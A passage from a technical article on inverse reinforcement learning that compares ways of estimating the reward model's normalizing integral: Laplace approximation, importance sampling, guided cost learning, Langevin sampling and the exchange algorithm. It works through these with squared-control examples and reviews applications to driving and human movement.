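Rounding off the corner restores the curvature, but the estimate of θ is still wrong. Suppose the true θ is 2 and the designer replaces |u| with √(u² + 0.01), which barely changes the reward. The Laplace estimate is then about 0.013. Away from zero the curve is almost straight, so the fitted quadratic's peak is far too distant and far too high, and only a tiny θ keeps the estimated regret small. Levine and Koltun require differentiable features and say that discontinuous ones suit their method poorly. This example suggests that smoothness isn't enough, because the curvature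 also has to stay roughly constant between the demonstration and the peak.

### Shared control and driving

Dragan and Srinivasa apply Laplace's method at a different point to predict which object a person is steering a robot arm towards. For each possible goal, they need the integrals over all paths from the start and over all paths from the current position. They expand each integral around its best path, where the gradient is zero, so only the lowest cost and the Hessian remain. This requires a plan for every goal, but the person's own path can be far from any of these best paths, which helps when they are using a clumsy interface. The method can also compare goals that are far apart. It is still local within each goal. If an arm can reach a bottle from either side of an obstacle, the expansion covers only the lower-cost side.

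Drivers react to one another, but earlier work that learned driving rewards with Levine and Koltun's method treated every other car as an obstacle moving on a fixed path, as Neumeyer, Oliehoek and Gavrila (2021) point out in *General-Sum Multi-Agent Continuous Inverse Optimal Control*. They extend the approximation to several people, each with their own reward. They expand every reward to second order and linearize the dynamics around the recorded movements, which produces a linear-quadratic game. Working backwards from the last step, they solve a set of linear equations for everyone's average action at once. These average actions form a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. Each person's actions have a Gaussian distribution around their average action, and the software adjusts θ to make the recorded actions likely.

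They tested this on simulated pairs whose true rewards they knew. In one test, agent 2 wanted to be near agent 1, while agent 1 wanted agent 2 to reach a certain place and so had to lead it there. These are some of the true and learned weights:

| | Truth | Multi-agent method | Single-agent method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading, quadratic attraction | 25 | 23.9 | 0 |
| Leading, Gaussian-shaped attraction | 25 | 34.3 | 0 |
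| Attraction, quadratic | −10 | −9.8 | −2.5 |
| Attraction, Gaussian-shaped | −10 | −8.0 | −3.7 |

The single-agent method can't learn the weight on leading because it holds agent 2's path fixed. Nothing agent 1 does can change the reward it gets for agent 2's position, so the gradient for that weight is zero. As with the two routes, the data are informative, but the derivatives leave out the relevant alternatives. When two agents only had to avoid each other at a crossing, the single-agent method did almost as well as the multi-agent one.

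The multi-agent method was nearly exact for quadratic rewards and clearly biased for Gaussian-shaped ones. Neumeyer and colleagues attribute part of the discrepancy to the grid they used to generate the data, but the second-order expansion is the obvious reason it was larger for the Gaussian-shaped rewards. The biased weights still predicted new movements almost as well as the true ones, with a log-likelihood of −3.37 against −3.36. In that setting, the bias matters for learning what the agents cared about but not for predicting their movements. The paper leaves alternatives to the Laplace approximation for future work.

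Later work on games has often covered only cases where the linear-quadratic assumptions hold exactly. *Inverse Linear-Quadratic Gaussian Differential Games* (2025) uses the fact that additive Gaussian noise doesn't change the players' feedback strategies in such games, so methods for the noiseless game still apply. *Infinite-Horizon Inverse Linear-Quadratic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* (2026) addresses noise that varies with the state and the controls.

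### Human movement

Neuroscientists who study reaching have less information than roboticists, because they can see the hand move but not the commands to the muscles or the noisy perceptions the person acts on. Straub, Schultheis and colleagues adapted local linearisation to this problem in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty* (2023). Their software estimates the controls that best explain the recorded states and linearises the dynamics around the recorded movement. One backward pass then gives an approximately optimal control law. A forward pass tracks what the person probably believed at each step and gives a Gaussian probability for the next observed state. Maximising the product of these probabilities yields the person's costs and the amount of noise in their senses and muscles.

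In one simulated task, an agent had to reach a target but could see its own position well only near a lamp, so it went to the lamp first. A maximum causal entropy baseline without a model of perception attributed the detour to a preference for the lamp, while Straub and colleagues' method correctly attributed it to poor eyesight. Across four simulated tasks with noisy perception, the method's median relative error in the parameters ranged from 0.11 to 0.41, compared with 0.93 to 3.82 for the baseline.

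That comparison is good evidence for modelling perception but little evidence of the linearization's accuracy, because the baseline used linearization too. The simulated agent in the lamp task also chose its movements with a controller based on local linearization, and such controllers solve the other tasks well. Straub and colleagues expect inaccurate results if a person's beliefs have several peaks, for instance if the person thinks an object may be in either of two places. They also doubt that the method would work on tasks the controller can't solve.

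Some recent methods also use trajectories from outside the neighbourhood of the demonstration. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) builds the partition function from a selected set of non-optimal trajectories and adjusts how much each one contributes. For traffic, *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Driver Interactions* (2026) uses a maximum entropy model based on sampled trajectories as its learned baseline. The candidate trajectories include both driving on and stopping to let another car pass. These are separate peaks, and a Gaussian around one misses the other.

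## The view that the integral should be estimated from weighted samples

An estimate of Z(θ) built from sampled trajectories can cover peaks that a local approximation leaves out, because the samples can include both stopping and driving on, or routes on both sides of an obstacle. The usual technique is importance sampling, which draws trajectories from a proposal distribution and weights each one to correct for how often the proposal produces trajectories like it. The proposal can be any convenient distribution.

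Sampling also only requires the software to evaluate the reward of each sample, so contacts, corners and neural network rewards cause no special trouble. If a robot produces the samples by moving, nobody needs a model of the dynamics, which is why Finn and colleagues chose sampling for guided cost learning. Under mild conditions, the estimate converges to the exact Z(θ) as the number of samples grows, which isn't true of the best trajectory's value or the Laplace approximation. But the number of samples needed can be impractically large.

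### The estimate and its gradient

Let q(τ) be the density of the proposal, which must be positive wherever exp(βR) is. Multiplying and dividing by q inside the integral gives

Z(θ) = ∫ [exp(βR(τ, θ)) / q(τ)] q(τ) dτ = E_q[exp(βR(τ, θ)) / q(τ)]

The last expression is an average over the proposal, so M samples τ₁, …, τ_M give the estimate

Ẑ(θ) = (1/M) Σⱼ wⱼ, with wⱼ = exp(βR(τⱼ, θ)) / q(τⱼ)

If the proposal produces one trajectory half as often as another with the same reward, the rarer one gets twice the weight. The average of Ẑ over repeated draws is exactly Z, whatever M is. The samples don't depend on θ, so differentiating the logarithm gives

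∇log Ẑ(θ) = β Σⱼ wⱼ ∇R(τⱼ, θ) / Σⱼ wⱼ

This weighted average replaces the model's average in the gradient of the log-likelihood. The same samples can be reused for many values of θ because only the weights change.

Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this weighted average to learn rewards in environments with unknown random dynamics. The transition probabilities appear both in the model's probability of a trajectory and in the proposal's, so they cancel. What remains is the weight

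U(τ)/π(τ) · exp(θ·Φ(τ))

where π(τ) is the probability of the trajectory's actions under the policy that produced the samples, and U(τ) is their probability under a baseline policy. The baseline acts as the reference measure. This is the whole-trajectory model, so it keeps that model's mistaken treatment of lucky outcomes.

The ideal proposal is the model distribution itself, because every weight then equals Z(θ) and a single sample would give the exact answer. But calculating the weight requires the proposal's density, which here contains Z(θ). The ideal proposal also changes whenever θ does.

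### How many samples are enough

The variance of Ẑ divided by Z² is (ρ − 1)/M, where ρ = E_q[w²]/Z² is the relative second moment of the weights. So M must be about as large as ρ for the standard deviation of Ẑ to be as small as Z.

For the squared-control example, let the proposal be a Gaussian with mean zero and variance s². Then for each control

ρ = θs / √(2θ − 1/s²)

With s = 1 and θ = 4, this is 4/√7, or about 1.51, which sounds harmless. But the weights of separate controls multiply, so for a movement with 100 controls ρ is 1.51 to the power 100, about 10¹⁸. The result depends only on the ratio of the proposal's variance to the model's:

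| Proposal variance ÷ model variance | ρ for one control | 100 controls | 700 controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.51 | 10¹⁸ | 10¹²⁶ |
| 2 | 1.15 | 1.8 million | 10⁴⁴ |
| 1.5 | 1.06 | 360 | 10¹⁸ |
| 1.1 | 1.004 | 1.5 | 18 |
| 0.8 | 1.03 | 25 | 6 billion |
| 0.5 or less | infinite | infinite | infinite |

All these proposals have the right centre and shape, which one could not expect for a real arm. Even so, a proposal with 1.5 times the right variance needs about 10¹⁸ samples for the arm's 700 torques.

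A proposal that is too narrow is more dangerous than one that is too wide. If the proposal's variance is half the model's or less, 2θ − 1/s² is no longer positive and the variance of Ẑ is infinite. Large controls are then sampled very rarely, but the squares of their weights grow at least as fast as their frequency falls. With a fixed proposal, the variance can become infinite partway through learning. At s = 1, it is finite for θ = 4 but infinite once θ drops to 0.5.

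With too few samples, Ẑ is usually too low, although it is correct on average. Suppose an estimator gives a tenth of Z in 99 runs out of 100, and about 90 times Z in the remaining run. The average of Ẑ is then Z, but the average of log Ẑ is 2.2 below log Z.

The Gaussian proposal with s = 1 behaves this way, but much more severely. With 100 controls, the sampled movements have a mean square of about 1, while the model at θ = 4 has 0.25. Among a thousand samples, the smallest mean square is typically about 0.61, and that sample supplies most of the total weight. The typical Ẑ is about 12 orders of magnitude too low. This error is harmful only because it changes with θ, and the weighted average of u² is about 0.6 instead of 0.25.

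### Fixed proposals

In two of their tests, Boularias and colleagues sampled trajectories with a uniform policy, which picks every action equally often. One test used a simulated racetrack with 5,100 states, five actions and three reward features, and the other used a 50-by-50 grid. In both, the method learned rewards close to the true ones from ten demonstrations. On the grid, ten sampled trajectories were enough.

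These results are encouraging for such a simple proposal, but they don't imply an accurate Z, because Boularias and colleagues measured the performance of the best policy under the learned reward, and that policy doesn't depend on the reward's overall scale. Uniform sampling also gets worse quickly as the number of dimensions grows. If each control in the squared-control example can range from −10 to 10, then at θ = 4, ρ is 11.3 for one control and about 10¹⁰⁵ for 100 controls.

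A natural alternative is to sample near the demonstrations, where the reward is presumably high. *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation* (Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues, 2013) develops a method of this kind for robot arms. Its objective is convex, and it requires only that the demonstrations be locally optimal. According to Finn and colleagues, it leaves out the division by the sampling density q.

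Leaving out the division by the proposal density q changes the model. The average of exp(βR) over the samples then estimates ∫ exp(βR) q dτ, so the proposal becomes the reference measure. In the squared-control example, a fixed zero-mean Gaussian proposal with variance s² gives θ = 4 − 1/s². This is 3 when s² = 1 and 0 when s² = 0.25, because the samples then match the demonstrations without any reward term.

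The answer is different again if small disturbances of each demonstration serve as the alternatives to that demonstration alone. For disturbances of variance s², the log-likelihood of a control u is approximately

(s²/2) · (θ − θ²u²)

With an average u² of 0.25, this is highest at θ = 2, half the correct value. More samples don't help, because the error comes from the missing division, not from noise.

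Aghasadeghi and Bretl, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals*, derived a similar sum from control theory. Like Dvijotham and Todorov, they tie the cost of using a control to the size of its noise. Under optimal control, the probability of a path is then proportional to exp(−S/λ), where S is the path's cost and λ is the constant linking noise to control cost. In a test with a point mass moving across a plane, they approximated the normalizer by a sum over one demonstration and 50 random variations of it, without correcting for the density of the variations.

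After each fit, their algorithm finds the best trajectory under the current cost, adds it to the sum and fits again. This is a sensible way to find low-cost alternatives that the random variations missed. But each added trajectory counts as one sample, however many similar trajectories there are around it. In the squared-control example, every added trajectory has zero effort, and enough of them would drive θ to zero, just as the best trajectory's value did.

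Studies of driving often use a planner to generate the alternative trajectories. The planner in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) finds collision-free paths, smooths them so that a car could follow them, and then adds a range of speed profiles. At a junction, it generates separate profiles for yielding and for going first. The paper estimates Z as the plain sum of exp(βR) over these trajectories.

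Wu and colleagues recognised that a planner's samples cluster at some feature values, which biases the probabilities. They therefore divide the feature space into bins and resample until each bin holds roughly the same number of samples. This removes the planner's bias from the reference measure, but the new measure, uniform over features, is equally arbitrary. For a single squared control, counting volume uniformly in u² gives θ = 8. For a movement of 100 controls with total effort as its feature, it gives θ = 0.08, which is fifty times too small. Far more combinations of controls produce high total effort than low total effort, but equal bins remove this difference, so the person's low effort no longer appears unusual.

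Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use about 30 candidate trajectories per scene. Each is a smooth five-second curve towards a target speed and lane, chosen from up to 11 speeds and three lanes. They assume that a driver imagines a few plans and chooses among them. If so, the partition function is a sum over the candidates, with no integral to estimate, and dividing by a sampling density would be a mistake. The assumption doesn't fit the recordings perfectly, because human driving is jerkier than any of the candidates. Huang and colleagues therefore had to replace each recorded trajectory with a smooth curve before comparing it with them.

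### When the objective has no maximum

A poor set of samples can bias the estimate of θ or even leave the estimated log-likelihood with no maximum.

In the example with a thousand samples, the demonstration has a total squared effort of 25 over 100 controls, and the lowest total among the samples is about 61. As θ grows, the demonstration's reward is −12.5θ, while log Ẑ falls roughly as −30.5θ. The estimated log-likelihood therefore rises by about 18 for each unit of θ, without limit. This couldn't happen with the exact Z, because the integral includes movements that take less effort than the demonstration.

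For any reward that is a weighted sum of features, the estimated log-likelihood is bounded only if the demonstrations' average features lie in the convex hull of the samples' features, meaning that some weighted average of the samples matches them. Otherwise, θ can be moved in a direction that raises the demonstrations' average reward more than any sample's. The condition is harder to meet with more features. With 37 features, the convex hull of 20 samples has no volume, so the demonstrations' average will almost certainly lie outside it.

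Boularias and colleagues require the features to match only within a tolerance εᵢ, which subtracts Σ|θᵢ|εᵢ from the objective. This makes the objective bounded again if the gap between the demonstrations and the hull is smaller than the tolerance.

A neural network cost function can make the objective unbounded even when the samples surround the demonstrations. The network can lower the cost without limit in a tiny region around each demonstration that contains no samples. This lowers the demonstrations' average cost without changing the estimate Ẑ. The exact integral would rise, because lowering the cost by b multiplies each region's contribution by exp(b).

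Finn and colleagues found that the objective frequently became unbounded when they trained on small batches. Their remedy was to count the demonstrations among the samples as well. To see why this works, take a batch with N demonstrations and M other samples, and let zᵢ be one over the density assigned to demonstration i. All the terms in the sum are positive and the logarithm is concave, so

log Ẑ ≥ log [ (1/(M + N)) Σᵢ zᵢ exp(−c(τᵢ)) ] ≥ −(1/N) Σᵢ c(τᵢ) + constant

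where c is the cost and the sums run over the demonstrations. The quantity that the software minimises, the demonstrations' average cost plus log Ẑ, therefore can't fall below a constant. Any cut in the cost of the demonstrations now raises Ẑ too.

Even with a bound, the estimate of θ may not be finite. If one demonstration with a mean square of 0.25 is pooled with a thousand samples that all have 0.6 or more, the demonstration's estimated probability keeps rising towards one as θ grows. A penalty on large weights, or early stopping, then determines the scale of the reward.

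### Guided cost learning

The variances in the table above suggest that the proposal should follow the model as θ changes. Guided cost learning does this by training a controller on the current cost and using it as the proposal:

1. Start with a random controller, or with one that roughly tracks the average demonstration.
2. Run the controller on the robot, and add the new trajectories to those from all earlier rounds.
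3. Update the cost by gradient steps on random batches of demonstrations and samples, counting the demonstrations among the samples.
4. Improve the controller slightly under the new cost, then return to step 2.

Finn and colleagues collected only five trajectories per round in their simulations. The method is practical on a physical robot because it never fully solves the control problem for any one cost function.

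The controller must not simply minimise the cost, because it would then produce the best trajectory every time. Instead it minimises E_q[c(τ)] − H(q), where H(q) = −E_q[log q(τ)] is the entropy of its trajectories. This objective is the right one because the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to the model distribution is

KL(q ‖ P) = E_q[c(τ)] − H(q) + log Z(θ)

The last term doesn't depend on q, so minimising the first two brings q as close as possible to the model distribution. Finn and colleagues checked this on a simulated point mass whose true distribution they knew. Without the entropy term, the method produced trajectories with about the right mean and no variance.

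The controller draws each control from a Gaussian whose mean is linear in the state. To improve the controller, the algorithm fits linear dynamics to the latest samples and solves the resulting linear-quadratic problem. It also limits how far the new trajectory distribution can move from the previous one, partly because the linear dynamics are accurate only near the previous trajectories and partly to avoid overfitting to a poor early cost.

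Such a controller produces a single Gaussian peak, and the divergence above penalizes q only lightly for what it leaves out. In the earlier example of two routes across a table, suppose both peaks are equally good and the controller covers only route A. Its divergence from the model is only log 2, or 0.69, and its weights are nearly equal, so they give no sign that half of Z is missing. An error in the peak's width can be just as hard to notice. In the squared-control example, a controller with half the right variance is only 0.10 per control above the minimum of its objective, but the variance of the resulting Ẑ is already infinite.

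Guided cost learning has two safeguards against this. The first is that it keeps the old samples. If they come from K controllers with densities q₁, …, q_K, the software divides by the average density, so the weight of sample j is

wⱼ = exp(−c(τⱼ)) / [ (1/K) Σ_κ q_κ(τⱼ) ]

The average density is at least 1/K times the density of any one controller, so the mixture's ρ is at most K times the ρ of the best controller in it. A controller that is too narrow therefore does limited harm if an earlier one was wide enough.

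The demonstrations are the second safeguard. At the correct θ they are samples from the model, so a proposal that is half demonstrations and half anything else has a ρ of at most 2 for any number of controls, a large improvement on 10¹⁸. This applies only near the correct θ. At θ = 2 in the squared-control example, the demonstrations have exactly half the model's variance, so using them alone would give Ẑ infinite variance.

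In practice, the density of the demonstrations is also unknown. Finn and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian to them and found that this worsened the match to the true distribution only slightly in the point-mass test. The fit could matter a great deal in harder problems. If the demonstrations dominate the weighted sum, the gradient for a sufficiently flexible cost function is zero when their weights are all equal. This happens when the cost is the negative log of the fitted density, up to a constant, so the learned cost would only reproduce the Gaussian.

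The cost itself was a neural network with about 3,000 to 16,000 parameters in the simulations, so Finn and colleagues added two penalties to limit its freedom. One penalises changes in the slope of the cost along a trajectory:

Σₜ [ (c(xₜ₊₁) − c(xₜ)) − (c(xₜ) − c(xₜ₋₁)) ]²

This discourages sharp dips, including dips at individual demonstrated states. The other is meant to make the cost fall steadily during a demonstration, which suits tasks with a definite end such as inserting a peg. (As printed, its formula penalises only rises of more than 1 from one step to the next, so it tolerates a cost that doesn't fall.)

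In *rePIRL*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) extend guided cost learning's weights beyond robotics, using them to learn rewards for the steps of a language model's reasoning. Each sampled answer's weight is its exponentiated reward divided by the model's probability of producing it.

### Leaving out the weights when the proposal follows the model

Leaving out the division by the proposal density q makes q the reference measure when q is fixed. If the proposal is updated to follow the model, q changes with θ, so the omission has a different effect.

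Suppose the controller has matched the model perfectly, so its trajectories have density exp(−c)/Z. The correct weights exp(−c)/q are then all equal, and the estimated gradient is a plain average over the samples. If the software leaves out q but keeps exp(−c), it counts low-cost trajectories twice, once because the controller produces them more often and again because they get larger weights. The result is an average under a density proportional to

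exp(−c) · exp(−c) = exp(−2c)

In the squared-control example, the controls have variance 1/θ, but the extra weighting reduces it to 1/(2θ). This is the factor k = ½ from the discussion of biased samplers, so learning stops at θ = 2, where the learned model's variance is 0.5, twice that of the demonstrations.

Finn and colleagues observed the same kind of error when they dropped the importance weights in the point-mass test. The trajectories had about the right mean but far too much variance. They attribute this practice to Kalakrishnan and colleagues and to Aghasadeghi and Bretl. Those two groups' methods used largely fixed samples, so the doubling of the variance doesn't directly apply to them, although their estimates are biased in the other ways described above.

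### The normalizer as a classifier's bias

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two models that train against each other. The generator produces samples, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a sample came from the real data rather than the generator. Finn and colleagues proved in their paper on GANs that guided cost learning is a GAN with the controller as the generator, the demonstrations as the real data, and a particular form of discriminator.

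If real and generated trajectories are equally common, the best possible discriminator outputs p/(p + q), where p is the density of the demonstrations. An ordinary GAN learns this ratio directly. But the software knows the controller's density q, so it only has to learn p, and it can use the maximum entropy model for that:

D(τ) = (exp(−c(τ))/Z) / (exp(−c(τ))/Z + q(τ)) = σ(−c(τ) − log q(τ) − log Z)

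Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function used in binary classification. The term −log Z is the classifier's bias, a single number added to every score. The software can therefore fit log Z as one more parameter, choosing the value that gives the best classification, instead of computing an integral.

What this produces is an importance sampling estimate. Setting the derivative of the classification loss with respect to log Z to zero gives the condition that D averages ½ over an equal mixture μ of demonstrations and generated trajectories. Substituting the formula for D and rearranging gives

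Z = E_μ[ exp(−c(τ)) / (½ exp(−c(τ))/Z + ½ q(τ)) ]

This is the weighted estimate with half its samples from the demonstrations, except that the current model supplies the demonstrations' unknown density. Z appears on both sides, and training the classifier solves the equation. At this Z, the gradient of the classification loss with respect to the cost parameters equals guided cost learning's gradient, provided one holds the denominators of the weights fixed while differentiating. The generator's loss also matches, since

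E_q[log(1 − D) − log D] = E_q[c(τ)] − H(q) + log Z

which is the controller's objective plus a constant.

The equivalence explains why the controller doesn't have to match the model exactly. With unlimited data, the best discriminator has exp(−c)/Z = p whatever q is, as long as q covers the demonstrations. In the squared-control example, a generator with variance 1 still gives θ = 4 and log Z = 0.23. The equivalence also requires the discriminator to include the generator's density q. The discriminator in generative adversarial imitation learning, a related method by Ho and Ermon, doesn't include it, so one can't recover the cost from that discriminator, and the policy is the only useful result.

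Classification still has the difficulty with many dimensions. With 100 controls and a generator of variance 1, the total squared effort is about 25 for demonstrations and about 100 for generated movements. A classifier can separate the two groups perfectly, and it can always lower its loss by increasing θ. The loss can't fall below zero, but θ still has no finite best value, as in the earlier example where one demonstration was added to a thousand samples.

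### Updates from very few samples

Some recent methods use so few samples that Ẑ could hardly be accurate. Ghanem, Howell and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to update the cost as soon as each demonstration arrives, for instance to infer an opponent's goals during a pursuit. The logarithm of a sum gets in the way, because it ties all the samples together. They replace it using an inequality for weights that lie between two positive constants a and b:

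log [(1/M) Σⱼ wⱼ] ≤ (1/M) Σⱼ log wⱼ + 2 log((a + b)/2) − log a − log b

Since log wⱼ = −c(τⱼ) − log q(τⱼ), and only c depends on θ, the new objective is the average cost of the demonstrations minus the average cost of the samples. The software pairs each demonstration with one sample, makes a single update that accounts for curvature, and discards both.

The inequality is correct but very loose. If the largest possible weight is e⁵⁰ times the smallest, the two sides can differ by almost 49, so lowering the bound needn't lower the original loss. A better justification for the new objective is that its gradient is an unweighted average over the samples, which is exactly right if the sampler matches the model. Ghanem and colleagues' sampler adds Gaussian noise of fixed covariance to the controls. In the squared-control example, a sampler with a fixed variance of 0.1 would push θ down at every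 update, whatever its value, because the sampler's movements are always gentler than the demonstrations.

In tests where every method used the same sampler, their method earned more reward during training than guided cost learning did. On a simulated running robot, for example, it averaged 0.50 and guided cost learning averaged −0.23, on a scale where the expert scores 1. These results are good evidence of fast learning, but reward measures the sampled behaviour, not the accuracy of the cost.

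The method in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* can work with a single alternative at a time. An optimal control solver generates each new trajectory from the current cost. With features Φ* for the demonstration and Φᵢ for alternative i, current cost weights w and a proposed change Δw, the algorithm chooses Δw to minimise

log [ 1 + Σᵢ γᵢ exp(−Δw·(Φᵢ − Φ*)) ], where γᵢ = exp(−w·(Φᵢ − Φ*))

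γᵢ contains no proposal density, unlike the importance weights in guided cost learning to which the paper compares it. Multiplying γᵢ by the other exponential gives the ordinary unweighted term at the new cost weights w + Δw. With one alternative trajectory, the formula is the loss of a classifier that compares the demonstration with the solver's latest trajectory. The algorithm accepts Δw only if the solver's next trajectory comes closer to the demonstration in its features or its cost.

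On a simulated seven-joint arm with 37 cost features, this method needed 14 trajectories in total, compared with 20 and 55 for two methods that started from random variations of the demonstration. The solver's early attempts went straight through the obstacles, which the random variations never did, so they gave more information about what to avoid. But the demonstration was the solver's optimal trajectory for a known cost, so the test included no human variability. With variable demonstrations, the method would ignore the width of the peak, as an estimate based only on the best trajectory's value does.

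## The view that one should sample from the model and never compute the integral

Trajectories sampled from the model distribution are enough to estimate the gradient of the log-likelihood without computing Z(θ). Guided cost learning trains a controller to produce trajectories and weights them to correct for the difference between the controller's distribution and the model's. A Markov chain needs no controller or weights. It starts from some trajectory and repeatedly changes it, using only the gradient of the reward with respect to the trajectory or the ratio of two trajectories' probabilities under the same θ. Z(θ) cancels in this ratio because it is the same for both trajectories.

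Sampling this way makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and with enough steps the samples follow it as closely as one likes. But it is hard to know how many steps are enough.

### Langevin steps on the controls

Xu and colleagues treat all the controls of a movement as one long vector u. Let c(u) be the total cost of the movement that u produces, with β = 1. One step of their sampler, called a Langevin step, is

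u ← u − (δ²/2) ∇c(u) + δz

where δ is the step size and z is fresh Gaussian noise with variance 1 for each control. The slope term lowers the cost, and the noise keeps the chain from settling at the lowest point. For small δ, the two balance when u has density exp(−c(u))/Z. The step uses the slope of the log density with respect to u, and log Z doesn't depend on u, so its slope is zero.

An early steering command affects the car's position at every later step, so the slope of the total cost with respect to that command includes its effects on all the later costs. Backpropagation through time computes the slopes for all the controls in one backward pass through the simulated movement. The driving trajectories had 40 steps, each with a steering angle and an acceleration.

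For each demonstration, the algorithm runs a chain from the same starting state in the same traffic. It then takes a gradient step on θ, using the average over the sampled movements in place of the model's average.

The best argument for this method is that it can handle long movements well. In the squared-control example, each control moves independently, so 700 controls need no more steps than one. Importance sampling needed about 10¹⁸ samples there, even with a proposal whose variance was only 1.5 times too large. A real arm requires more steps, because the direction of sharpest curvature in the cost limits the step size, while the flattest direction determines how many steps the chain needs. If the two curvatures differ by a factor of 10,000, the chain needs thousands of steps.

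The method also needs a cost whose slope can guide the chain. Suppose the person gets a fixed bonus for touching a button. The bonus has zero slope both on and off the button, so it has no effect on the chain's steps. An accept-or-reject test after each step would correct this, but Xu and colleagues' algorithm doesn't include one.

### Chains that stop early

Xu and colleagues stop each chain after 64 steps. Stopping earlier is tempting because cutting this to 8 steps reduced the time for one pass through their data from about three minutes to 40 seconds.

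The squared-control example shows what stopping early does to the estimate. Suppose every chain starts at u = 0 and δ = 0.1. Each step multiplies u by 1 − δ²θ/2 and adds noise with variance 0.01. Learning stops when the final controls have a mean square of 0.25:

| Langevin steps | Learned θ |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0 |
| 32 | 1.7 |
| 64 | 3.7 |
| 128 | 4.0 |
| Unlimited | 4.04 |

With fewer than 25 steps, the noise can't spread the controls as widely as they are spread in the demonstrations, even with no penalty on effort, so θ falls to zero. The value in the last row differs slightly from 4 because the steps have a finite size.

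Xu and colleagues advise using the same number and size of sampling steps for prediction as for training. I would call this a warning sign in any other field of statistics, because a correct cost function should predict best with the most accurate sampler.

The learned cost may partly compensate for where the short chains end up, as happened with the image models that Nijkamp and colleagues trained.

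Another method, contrastive divergence, starts each chain at a demonstration. In the squared-control example, the chains start with the right spread and keep it only if the model has the same spread. The estimate is 4.04 even with a single step.

### Separate routes and a learned starting point

Starting the chain at the demonstrations doesn't help when it has to move between routes. If two routes have peaks ten standard deviations apart and the chain takes steps of a tenth of a standard deviation, it needs roughly 40 million steps on average to cross from one to the other.

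In the earlier example of two routes, B has a bonus of θ over A, and the correct θ is 2.2 if the person takes B nine times out of ten. If half the chains start near each route and none cross, half the samples are on B whatever θ is. The gradient is always 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so θ rises without limit. If the chains instead start at the demonstrations, nine tenths of the samples are on B, the gradient is zero, and θ never changes. The Laplace approximation fails in the same way as this second case, since the choice of route has no effect on θ there either.

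Xu and colleagues suggest that the noise helps the chain avoid poor local solutions. This is plausible for shallow dips in the cost, but 64 small steps won't move a car's trajectory from one side of an obstacle to the other.

They also train a generator network to give the chains a better start. At each time step it takes the current state, the road conditions and some random noise ξ, and outputs a control. A few Langevin steps then refine the resulting trajectory. The refined trajectories are used to update the cost, and the generator learns to reproduce them from the same ξ by minimising the squared error. With the generator, 8 Langevin steps predicted positions about as accurately as 32 steps without it.

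Xu and colleagues argue that the generator comes to match the model distribution. A squared-error fit doesn't generally produce that match, because the noise in the Langevin steps is unrelated to ξ and the fit averages it away. In the squared-control example, the generator's controls shrink each round while θ is positive. They eventually reach zero if the chains are long enough to give a positive θ, and the estimates are then the same as in the table. So the generator can learn where the good movements are, which is what matters for predicting positions, without learning how widely people's movements vary around them. If it never produces a movement on one of the routes, the refinement is unlikely to find that route.

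### Optimizing instead of sampling

Xu and colleagues also try a variant that replaces the samples with the single best movement. They find this movement either by removing the noise from the Langevin step, which leaves ordinary gradient descent, or by using a standard trajectory optimizer. The update to θ stays the same.

This variant can match the demonstrations' average behaviour but not its spread. Suppose a person aims each control u at an unknown target g, with reward −θ(u − g)²/2, where θ measures how much they care about hitting the target. The demonstrated controls have mean 1 and variance 0.25. The optimal control is g, so the updates correctly move g to 1. But the demonstrations' squared distance from that target averages 0.25, while the optimal control's is always zero, so every update lowers θ. Sampling gives g = 1 and θ = 4.

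Xu and colleagues also describe the procedure as a game, in which the optimizer lowers the quantity

V = average cost of the optimized movements − average cost of the demonstrations

and the cost parameters raise it. If the optimizer finds the true minimum, V is minus the demonstrations' average regret, so the game has the same zero-cost solution as the method based on the best trajectory's value. They defend the approach on the grounds that the aim is good control, not a model of human variability. That is reasonable for a car that only has to drive, provided that the features allow the averages to match.

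### The exchange algorithm

Sampling can also replace the normalizer in Bayesian inference. The standard Metropolis–Hastings algorithm proposes a new value θ′ near the current θ and accepts it with a probability that depends on the ratio of their posteriors. For one demonstration τ, that ratio contains Z(θ)/Z(θ′).

The exchange algorithm, which Park and Haran credit to Murray and colleagues (2006), removes this ratio with one extra draw. After proposing θ′, the software samples an auxiliary trajectory y from the model distribution under θ′. It then accepts θ′ with probability min(1, A), where, for a symmetric proposal,

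A = [P(θ′) P(τ | θ′) P(y | θ)] / [P(θ) P(τ | θ) P(y | θ′)]

The numerator and the denominator each contain 1/Z(θ) once and 1/Z(θ′) once, so both normalizers cancel:

A = [P(θ′)/P(θ)] · exp(β[R(τ, θ′) − R(τ, θ) + R(y, θ) − R(y, θ′)])

Cornish and Wang (2026), in *A categorical account of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm*, present this as a swap. Before the swap, θ explains the demonstration and θ′ explains the auxiliary trajectory. Afterwards, θ′ explains the demonstration and θ explains the auxiliary trajectory.

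The algorithm is exact if the chain satisfies detailed balance, meaning that in the long run it moves from θ to θ′ as often as from θ′ to θ. Up to a constant, the rate of moves from θ to θ′ through a particular y is

P(θ) P(τ | θ) P(y | θ′) · min(1, A) = min( P(θ) P(τ | θ) P(y | θ′), P(θ′) P(τ | θ′) P(y | θ) )

Swapping θ and θ′ leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so the two rates are equal for every y.

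In effect, the factor exp(β[R(y, θ) − R(y, θ′)]) is an importance sampling estimate of Z(θ)/Z(θ′) from a single sample. It may be very noisy, but the noise doesn't bias the posterior. It only causes more rejections. In the squared-control example with a flat prior,

log A = (θ′ − θ)(Σy² − Σu²)/2

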